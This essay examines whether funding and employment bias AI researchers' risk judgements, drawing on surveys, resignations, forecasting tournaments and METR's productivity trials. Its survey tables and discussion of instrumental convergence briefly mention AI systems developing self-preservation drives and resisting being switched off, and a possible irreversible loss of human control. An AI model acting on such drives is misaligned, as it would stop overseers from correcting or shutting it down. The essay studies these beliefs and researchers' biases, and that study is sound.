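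None of these four papers tests whether industry-funded researchers reach different conclusions from other researchers on the same question, and no such test of AI research appears to exist as of October 2026. Researchers could follow Cochrane's approach and collect papers on a single kind of claim, such as whether a filter stops a model from answering dangerous requests. People who did not know the funders would mark each conclusion as favourable or not, and the researchers would then compare the rates for industry-funded papers and the rest. If the industry-funded papers were favourable more often, the reason might still be that companies had funded the better filters.

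### From courts, audit and medicine to AI

The court experiment applies best to AI evaluators who are hired for a specific job and know what the client hopes to hear. It suggests that they will be more biased when judging from a model's answers whether it was trying to deceive someone than when counting the computers it broke into. We can't predict from it how large the bias will be. The forensic experts had met their client for 15 minutes, whereas a developer's employees may have worked there for years. Longer ties could produce a much stronger bias, but the experiments by Moore and colleagues don't clearly support the idea that bias grows with money or closeness.

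A prosecutor wants a high risk score, but a developer may want a high score on one test and a low score on another. An evaluator paid by the developer might then be biased upwards on the first test and downwards on the second, and a study that averaged the two could miss both biases.

An outside evaluator whom an AI developer chooses and pays is in a similar position to the auditors, but the experiment found only a modest effect and used invented accounts. The ways of getting a favorable result in medical research apply to AI better than the ratios from medicine do. An AI developer can choose which rival model to compare with, how many attempts to allow and which tests to publish. Drug trials generally follow stricter rules than AI tests, including public registration before they start, so AI developers may have more freedom to make choices that suit them.

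The court experiment could be adapted to AI fairly cheaply. Researchers could hire professional evaluators to grade the same set of model transcripts for signs of deception. They would tell a third of the evaluators that the client was the developer, a third that it was an insurer reluctant to cover the model, and a third that it was a court with no stake in the answer. Researchers could then compare the first two groups' grades with the court group's to see which had shifted, and by how much.

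## What AI researchers say about risk, by employer and field

The evidence on how AI researchers' jobs relate to their views comes mainly from surveys, because researchers aren't assigned to employers at random. Surveys can't show that motive caused a difference in views between groups, but finding no difference can weaken the claim that motive leads the groups to different views.

### What 1,580 authors of AI papers think

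The longest-running series of surveys began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the main figures. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake.

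Respondents estimated the chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

Such figures cover both human extinction and outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, yet people often quote them as the chance of extinction alone. After the 2023 round, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

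The answers on risk seem fairly robust to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two differently worded questions about extinction or a similar outcome. One of the four variants gave a median of 10%, and the others gave 5%. Answers about timing were much more sensitive to wording. In the latest round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since a change of wording moved the answer by 56 years, there is reason to be cautious about reading a motive into a small difference between two groups of experts.

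The low response rate is a bigger problem for the risk estimates. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up only about 34% of the people invited, instead of the 51% in the sample. If they were half as likely to reply, they would make up about 68%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked how readily different groups had taken part in the 2023 round. But such checks can't compare groups by opinion, because nobody can look up the opinions of people who didn't answer.

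The survey is also a poor guide to what staff at AI developers think. The companies building the most advanced models now publish less at the six venues, so the sample probably contains too few of their researchers. The headline figures combine all employers and levels of seniority, so they cannot show whether people with equity worry less than those without it.

### Safety researchers, academics and industry staff

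Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did compare professional groups. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for six of the statements:

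| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
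| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers answered differently. But the averages imply that only about 7 safety researchers and 14 industry staff rated these statements. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, industry staff and academics differed by 0.30, with a margin of error of roughly 0.7, so either group could be the more worried one. The gap of 1.70 between safety researchers and academics is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few people.

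In the table, safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than academics to expect AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The two groups disagreed far more about whether people could simply switch such a system off.

Field's own explanation is unfamiliarity with AI safety. He asked participants how well they knew four ideas from the field, including instrumental convergence. This is the claim that AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but his detailed results show otherwise.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight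 (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. That is possible, but the correlation between knowing what instrumental convergence is and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read more about safety. The safety researchers in the sample, who know such terms from their work, could also produce part of the correlation.

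In the same data, safety researchers knew slightly less than other participants about standard machine learning, especially difficult topics such as Markov random fields (a type of statistical model). A sceptic could use this to argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. Each group knows its own field's vocabulary best, which is little evidence of which group is right.

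The survey randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, to test whether reading about the danger would change their minds. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the warnings clearly changed participants' beliefs. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak substitute for knowing a literature. Still, this was the most direct test of the unfamiliarity explanation, and it did not clearly support it.

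### Staff at the leading developers

Field's industry group included engineers of all kinds. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who included staff at the companies building the most advanced models. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, with researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and from universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do.

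Forecasts differ in a similar way. According to Portfolio, the typical member of a large expert panel expects much less AI progress than the heads of the leading developers do.

Company staff may expect faster progress because they have inside information, because people who expect it are more likely to join these companies, or because they hold equity. Academics have a stake too, since explosive progress inside a few companies would leave university research behind. Twenty-five interviews are not enough to separate these explanations, and expecting faster progress is different from expecting disaster.

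A larger comparison would need to recruit every group by the same rules. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to this. It surveyed 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries, and 79% of them completed all three rounds of questions. However, it defined experts as people with knowledge or experience of harms from AI, so researchers who had never thought the harms worth studying would be missing. Their absence could make every sector look more worried than it is.

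### Playing the danger down or playing it up

Critics accuse AI developers' staff both of playing the danger down and of playing it up, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Staff may have a reason besides money to play it down, since it is uncomfortable to believe that your work might kill people.

Scott Alexander rejects the accusation that AI companies play up the risk of extinction. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes three versions of it. In the first, talk of extinction is advertising, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. In the second, it distracts the public from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use. In the third and most popular version, companies want governments to conclude that only a few big, politically connected firms should build AI.

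Critics can say this without thinking that executives are lying. People have little reason to examine a belief closely if it impresses investors and annoys nobody important. A company can also sincerely support strict rules and still profit from them. If a safety licence cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend all of it.

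Researchers' own priorities give the distraction argument some support. In the latest AI Impacts survey, Portfolio reports, 83% of respondents said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Company leaders who talk mostly about extinction therefore don't reflect the typical researcher's priorities. But these figures do not show that companies invented the danger, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

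The two accusations lead to different predictions. If staff exaggerate to sell, they should sound more worried in public than in an anonymous survey, where they have nobody to sell to. If self-interest has made them sincerely underestimate the risks, they should worry less than comparable academics even in an anonymous survey. The industry staff Field surveyed were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but chance could easily explain the difference, and most of them may have had no stake in an advanced model.

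The best-known testimony about private opinion comes from Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before he resigned in September 2026. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, quotes him as writing that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, their public warnings understate their real opinions, the reverse of what the advertising theory predicts. But he is only one witness, and he had already decided that the companies were behaving recklessly.

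### Were the warnings there before the companies?

In his October 2026 reply to the critics, Alexander argues that the theories about advertising, distraction and favourable rules are clearly false. He also thinks such a plot would be stupid, but his case depends mainly on two claims about evidence.

One argument is that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned as those with them. He cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents he describes as mostly academics. The survey does show that many researchers with no AI product to sell take the danger seriously. Even if worried people were twice as likely to reply, about a third of those invited would put the risk at 10% or more, which is hard to explain as company marketing.

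"Just as concerned" is a stronger claim, which the survey can't support because it has no comparable group of developers' staff. Field found no clear difference between academics and industry staff, but his groups were too small to show that the two are equally worried. The 25 interviews suggest that the two sides expect different amounts of progress. Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the unaffiliated experts, although Hinton left Google only in 2023, when he began to warn the public full-time. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (a major prize in computer science) with him, is a better example. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander stresses this, but LeCun's view is no better evidence about motive than that of a company head who plays up the danger.

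He also claims that company leaders held these views before they had AI companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk of superintelligence with safety researchers in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

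These dates are strong evidence against the idea that the leaders made up the danger to help their companies. Amodei's case is the most convincing, because he had the least to gain at the time. The dates are weaker evidence about how the leaders use the belief now, since a person can sincerely hold a view for ten years and then express it more forcefully when it becomes useful.

The dates are also consistent with a different kind of motivated reasoning. From the belief that AI could destroy humanity, the founders concluded that they should build it themselves rather than that nobody should, and their conclusion was the more exciting and profitable one. Altman's 2015 statement already contained a convenient version of this argument, that good regulation would, as Alexander quotes him, "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". If wishful thinking affected the founders, it may have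 influenced their confidence that they were the good guys more than their estimate of the danger, and surveys of risk estimates would not detect that influence.

### People who gave up money to warn

Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement against interest, one that harms the person who makes it, because people seldom invent such statements. Several former employees of AI developers have given warnings of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander thinks Coxon probably also gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

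Such a sacrifice makes the advertising theory very unlikely for that person, since someone who wanted to raise the value of a company's shares would keep them. People who resign in protest can still gain attention, admiration and a new career. Kokotajlo went on to start a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he would now find it awkward to decide that the danger was small.

Giving up the shares is also much better evidence that Kokotajlo's belief is sincere than that it is true. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Anyone who believes that would place less value than a sceptic on shares that might pay out in ten years. Giving them up therefore fits his stated belief well, but it would fit equally well if his estimate were wrong.

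Employees who leave AI developers with a public warning are not typical of their colleagues. At a hypothetical developer with 3,000 staff, 90 might think that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. If 30 of those 90 resign in protest and everyone else who leaves does so quietly, the public will hear 30 alarming statements and no reassuring ones, although 97% of the staff disagreed. Alexander says that dozens of people have left to raise the alarm. We can't tell from that number how worried a typical employee is unless we also know how many others left and what they thought.

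Researchers who leave AI developers were often worried about risk before they left. Paul Christiano founded a research nonprofit after leaving OpenAI in 2021, but he was already on OpenAI's safety team in 2017. When other researchers backed Coxon's warning in September 2026, Christiano said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His departure therefore does not show that leaving a developer lets people see a danger they missed while it was paying them.

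Coxon's statement is more useful than most resignation letters because it also describes people who stayed. According to International Business Times, he said that many at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt locked in a race. Staff at both companies earn their living from advanced AI, so that alone can't explain the difference. Selection might explain it, since Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic partly over safety, and the new company probably attracted people who shared their fears. Coxon may also have heard more from colleagues who agreed with him.

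Researchers could separate selection from the effect of the job by asking AI developers' staff for anonymous risk estimates every year, both before and after they leave. Those who leave for reasons unrelated to AI risk, such as a partner's new job or an office closure, would be the most informative. If working for a developer had suppressed their worry, their estimates should rise after they leave and sell their shares. If their estimates stayed the same, the dramatic resignations would more likely reflect selection, with worried staff being more likely to leave.

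### The safety side's stakes

Safety researchers' own commitments can affect survey results as well as their opinions. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which trains people to work on AI safety and also funded his study. Someone who has just won a place on such a programme is unlikely to say in a study it funded that catastrophic risks are overstated. But few people who believed that would have applied, so selection explains the fellows' answers at least as well as motivated reasoning does.

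AI Impacts also has a public position on AI risk. Its website has a post called "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". Researchers who dismiss the danger may be less willing to answer its survey, though anyone who suspects that the project's views shaped the questions can check their wording.

Money is probably not the strongest influence on safety researchers, since many could earn more at an AI developer, although safety organisations depend on donors who worry about AI risk. Donors and developers can be the same people. Musk, for example, agreed to give $10 million to AI safety after one of the field's first conferences, according to Alexander, and now leads an AI company.

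The closeness of the community may matter more. Amodei's 2013 debate was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Four years later, Amodei and Christiano were working together on safety at OpenAI. So the company leaders, the people who left and the nonprofits that warn about the companies often learned from the same arguments and from each other. This history counts against the theory that companies invented the danger for profit, because the belief predates the profits. But it also makes agreement among these people weaker evidence than it looks.

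Suppose that ten experts reach the same alarming conclusion, and that each expert's opinion alone would be twice as likely if the danger were real. If they worked independently, the combined likelihood ratio would be 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. If all ten had simply accepted one argument from the same source, it would still be 2. For AI safety researchers, the ratio must lie between these figures, since they check and dispute each other's arguments. The opinions of sceptical academics who trained in the same departments aren't fully independent either.

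A fellowship could measure how much joining this community changes people's views. If it had more good applicants than places, it could choose among the borderline ones at random and, a year later, ask everyone in that draw for their risk estimates. Any consistent difference between those accepted and those rejected would have to come from the fellowship. The fellows might have changed their views because they knew the arguments better, rather than because of new friends and career hopes, so the researchers would also need to test what each group had learned.

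### How suspicious should a reader be?

The AI safety researcher Mary Phuong has advised people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. The advice is sensible, but following it is difficult without knowing which way the pay would push her. Suppose that half of all AI systems of some kind are dangerous, and that an unbiased expert calls 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones dangerous. For an expert who plays danger down, let those rates be 60% and 8%, and for one who plays it up, 92% and 40%. After hearing the verdict, a reader should put the chance that the system is dangerous at:

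| What the reader assumes about the expert | Verdict: dangerous | Verdict: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80% | 20% |
| Plays danger down | 88% | 30% |
| Plays danger up | 70% | 12% |
| Biased, with either direction equally likely | 76% | 24% |

If the direction is unknown, the corrections for the two biases mostly cancel, leaving a shift of only four points back towards even odds. The surveys have not established which way developers' staff lean, so when the reader knows only a researcher's employer, the last row is the most reasonable one to use.

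## Experts' forecasts about AI checked against outcomes

Researchers can soon compare an expert's forecast of next year's AI test scores with the actual scores and see how far the expert was wrong and in which direction, whereas nobody yet knows whose survey answers about AI risk are right.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their credentials. Experts who explained most events with one theory forecast worse than those who drew on several ideas, and they did worst on long-range questions in their own field. When their forecasts failed, they often said that they had been nearly right, or right but too early. Motivated reasoning could explain these errors,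 because experts known for a theory have a stake in defending it, but so could simply trusting the theory too much.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The scorer squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome for each question, then averages the squares across all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

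Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. If they think an event is 70% likely, they can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.25 by saying 90%. Exaggerating to help a cause therefore worsens their expected score, whereas an ordinary survey has no such penalty.

Suppose that two researchers, Anna and Ben, forecast whether AI will reach four milestones within a year:

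| Milestone | Anna | Ben | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | Reached |
| B | 80% | 40% | Reached |
| C | 60% | 20% | Not reached |
| D | 50% | 10% | Not reached |

Anna's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.25, which average to a Brier score of 0.165. Ben has the same score because his errors are the same four numbers in reverse order. But half the milestones were reached, so Anna's average forecast of 70% was 20 points too high and Ben's average of 30% was 20 points too low. Anyone looking for bias therefore needs the average error, with its plus or minus sign, as well as the Brier score.

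Comparisons between forecasters are also unreliable when they answer different questions, because someone who picks easy ones will look skilled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a correction that gives less credit for good forecasts on easy questions and smaller penalties for bad forecasts on hard ones.

### The 2022 tournament

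The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, whose record was on short-term questions. Participants tried to persuade each other as well as to forecast well.

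AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk from AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Either group could accuse the other of bias. The experts had chosen to work on AI, some because they thought it dangerous, and the superforecasters had made their reputations partly by doubting dramatic predictions.

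By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the results for AI show that both groups had expected slower progress. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
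| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for superforecasters, which is some evidence that knowledge of the field helped. It also counts against the idea that AI experts exaggerate progress to make their subject seem important, since they too underestimated it. But the four results are closely related and could all have come from the same improvement in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be.

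The climate questions suggest another explanation. Experts expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did on both subjects, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and AI happened to be the field where high expectations were more accurate.

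Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving trends.

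### The Institute's current panel

The Institute now collects monthly forecasts from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI model would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent results such as this one that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" AI progress.

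GPT-5.2 achieved its score on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The test's organisers keep changing the problems, so later models could score lower on a harder set. The forecast will still count as too low, because the Institute has said that the final answer will be at least 33%. A reader commented under the Institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem independently would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck is thus an unlikely explanation for any one model's score, but the question counts the best score among many models, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

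The superforecasters' predictions also varied widely around the median. A quarter of them had expected progress rapid enough to reach a score of at least 60% by 2030.

In a later round, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

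Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, panel members slightly raised their ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040. They used a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. We can infer little about bias from these small changes, since firm priors could also explain them.

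### Testing errors for motive

Ignorance can make forecasts wrong without biasing them towards anyone's interests. If nobody foresees a breakthrough, developers' staff, academics and safety researchers should all underestimate progress. If motivated reasoning is the cause, each group's errors should instead favour its own commitment, and the errors should change direction if the commitment is reversed.

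Subtracting one group's error from another's on the same questions measures only how far apart their forecasts were, which a survey could have measured without the outcomes. If developers' staff give an event a 70% chance and academics give it 40%, their errors (forecast minus outcome) differ by 30 points whether or not the event happens. To find out which group was wrong and by how much, researchers have to compare each group's forecasts with how often such events happen. If they happen 40% of the time, the staff's forecasts were too high. If they happen 55% of the time, both groups were off by 15 points, in opposite directions.

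A better test would have staff at two rival developers forecast results for both companies' next models. Suppose each model reaches 50% of a set of targets, and company A's staff had predicted 60% for their own model and 45% for the rival's. Their forecasts were 10 points too high for their own model and 5 points too low for the rival's, which favoured their employer by 15 points in total. If company B's staff favoured their own model by a similar amount, general optimism about AI could not explain both results.

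If staff at AI companies forecast too high for their own company's model, a motive could explain the error. Inside information would not, because knowing more about the model should make their forecasts more accurate. But people who already expect more from a company's models may be more likely to work there, so researchers would also need to follow forecasters who change employers. They would need to keep the forecasts anonymous as well.

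Nobody appears to have published such a test as of October 2026. In early rounds of the Institute's panel, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave broadly similar forecasts. But "industry" covers many jobs with no stake in an advanced model, and similar forecasts don't show how people would judge their own employer's products.

There is better evidence on people's prior views. The Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysis covers 421 people who answered a survey about 2025, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI. They were unusually worried: half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human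 extinction, above 10%. If their views had biased them, they should have forecast too much progress and too much alarm. These were their median forecasts:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
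| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Only the software and public opinion forecasts were too high. The group also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it did. On the whole, the errors were not in the direction this group's beliefs would predict. The public opinion forecast is the exception, possibly because people who are very worried about AI wrongly assume that others are becoming worried too.

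Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to forecast faster gains on tests, but the two groups were about equally accurate. That does not rule out bias. The median forecasts for several tests were close to the actual results, so one group could have been slightly too high and the other slightly too low. Comparing the groups' average signed errors would show whether this happened, but not whether wishes or honest theories caused the difference.

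### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

Scoring can also test people's beliefs about their own experience. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR with 16 programmers, who worked on large, established software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each job to allow or forbid AI. The programmers completed 246 jobs and were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used tools from early 2025.

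METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the jobs | 76 minutes |
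| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the programmers down by 19%, with a 95% range from 2% to 39%. Even after using the tools for months, they thought AI had made them faster.

The experts' predictions give little reason to think that motivated reasoning caused their errors. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI developers and others were academics, but Becker and colleagues do not report their predictions separately. The economists, however, had less reason to want AI tools to succeed, and they were just as wrong. Both the economists and the machine learning experts had good grounds for optimism, because earlier trials had found that AI made programmers 21% or 56% faster. Those trials used tasks set by the researchers, often simple ones. In METR's trial, the programmers already knew their projects extremely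 well, and the AI often lacked unwritten knowledge about the code.

The programmers' own error is more surprising because they recorded how long each job took. METR calculated the slowdown from those records, and the length of the programmers' screen recordings gave a similar result, so the programmers could report the time spent on a single job well enough. But they did each job only once, with AI either allowed or not, so they could not see how long it would have taken the other way. To notice the slowdown, they would have had to compare average times across many jobs of varying difficulty.

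Working with AI may also have felt easier. The recordings show that programmers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking up information, and a larger share writing instructions to the AI, checking its output, waiting or doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, although at least one noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using the main AI tool. People might reasonably accept slower work if it is less tiring, and they could then mistake ease for speed. Memorable successes may also have made AI seem faster. One programmer believed AI had saved him three hours on an unfamiliar kind of task.

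The programmers could tell which jobs suited AI but overestimated how much it helped. It did not slow them down on the jobs where they predicted the largest time savings, and it slowed them most where they predicted the smallest. Wishful thinking could have raised all their estimates by a similar amount without changing the order, though strong enthusiasm might be expected to impair both kinds of judgement.

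METR could test whether wishful thinking contributed to the error by showing the recordings to programmers with no stake in AI tools and asking them to estimate the time saved. If these observers overestimated it as much as the participants did, the difficulty of the comparison would be enough to explain the error. If only the participants overestimated it, the cause might be motive, or it might be that the work felt easier to them, which observers could not feel.

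### The follow-up and its missing tasks

These results describe early 2025, and AI tools have improved since then. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 jobs, for $50 an hour instead of the original $150. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the time needed by 18% for the returning programmers, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, it estimated a 4% cut, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

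METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers now refuse to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stay out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. If a programmer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, holding back those three will make the measured saving 10%, although the true saving over all ten is 25%. The lower pay probably made the problem worse. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while waiting, which made it hard to record the time spent on one job.

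*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) supports the concern about missing jobs. It estimates speed-ups from about 5% to 25% in different contexts, and about 20% overall under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing people and jobs. The true size of the effect is still uncertain, but METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

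To reduce the selection effects, METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. It might also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it could drive away more of those who dislike working without AI, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect.

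The missing jobs also make it harder to judge the original programmers. Their belief that AI saved them time was wrong in early 2025 but may have been right a year later, even if they had become no better at judging it. A scored forecast tests a belief about one period, and AI is changing quickly enough that the result may not hold for the next.

### Why these scores say little about catastrophe

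In the 2022 tournament, the people who best forecast short-term AI progress disagreed about its long-term danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores gave neither the more worried nor the less worried forecasters extra credibility.

This shows only that the scores gave no basis for choosing which long-term estimates to trust. Skill at short-term forecasting may still be useful for judging catastrophe. The two tasks also differ, because someone can correctly predict next year's test results by extending a trend, but the chance of extinction depends on how future systems behave, how well people control them and how governments respond, which the trend in test scores does not settle.

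More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. For one, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Such questions can test forecasts over eight years instead of three, though they are still more about what AI can do than about whether it will kill people.

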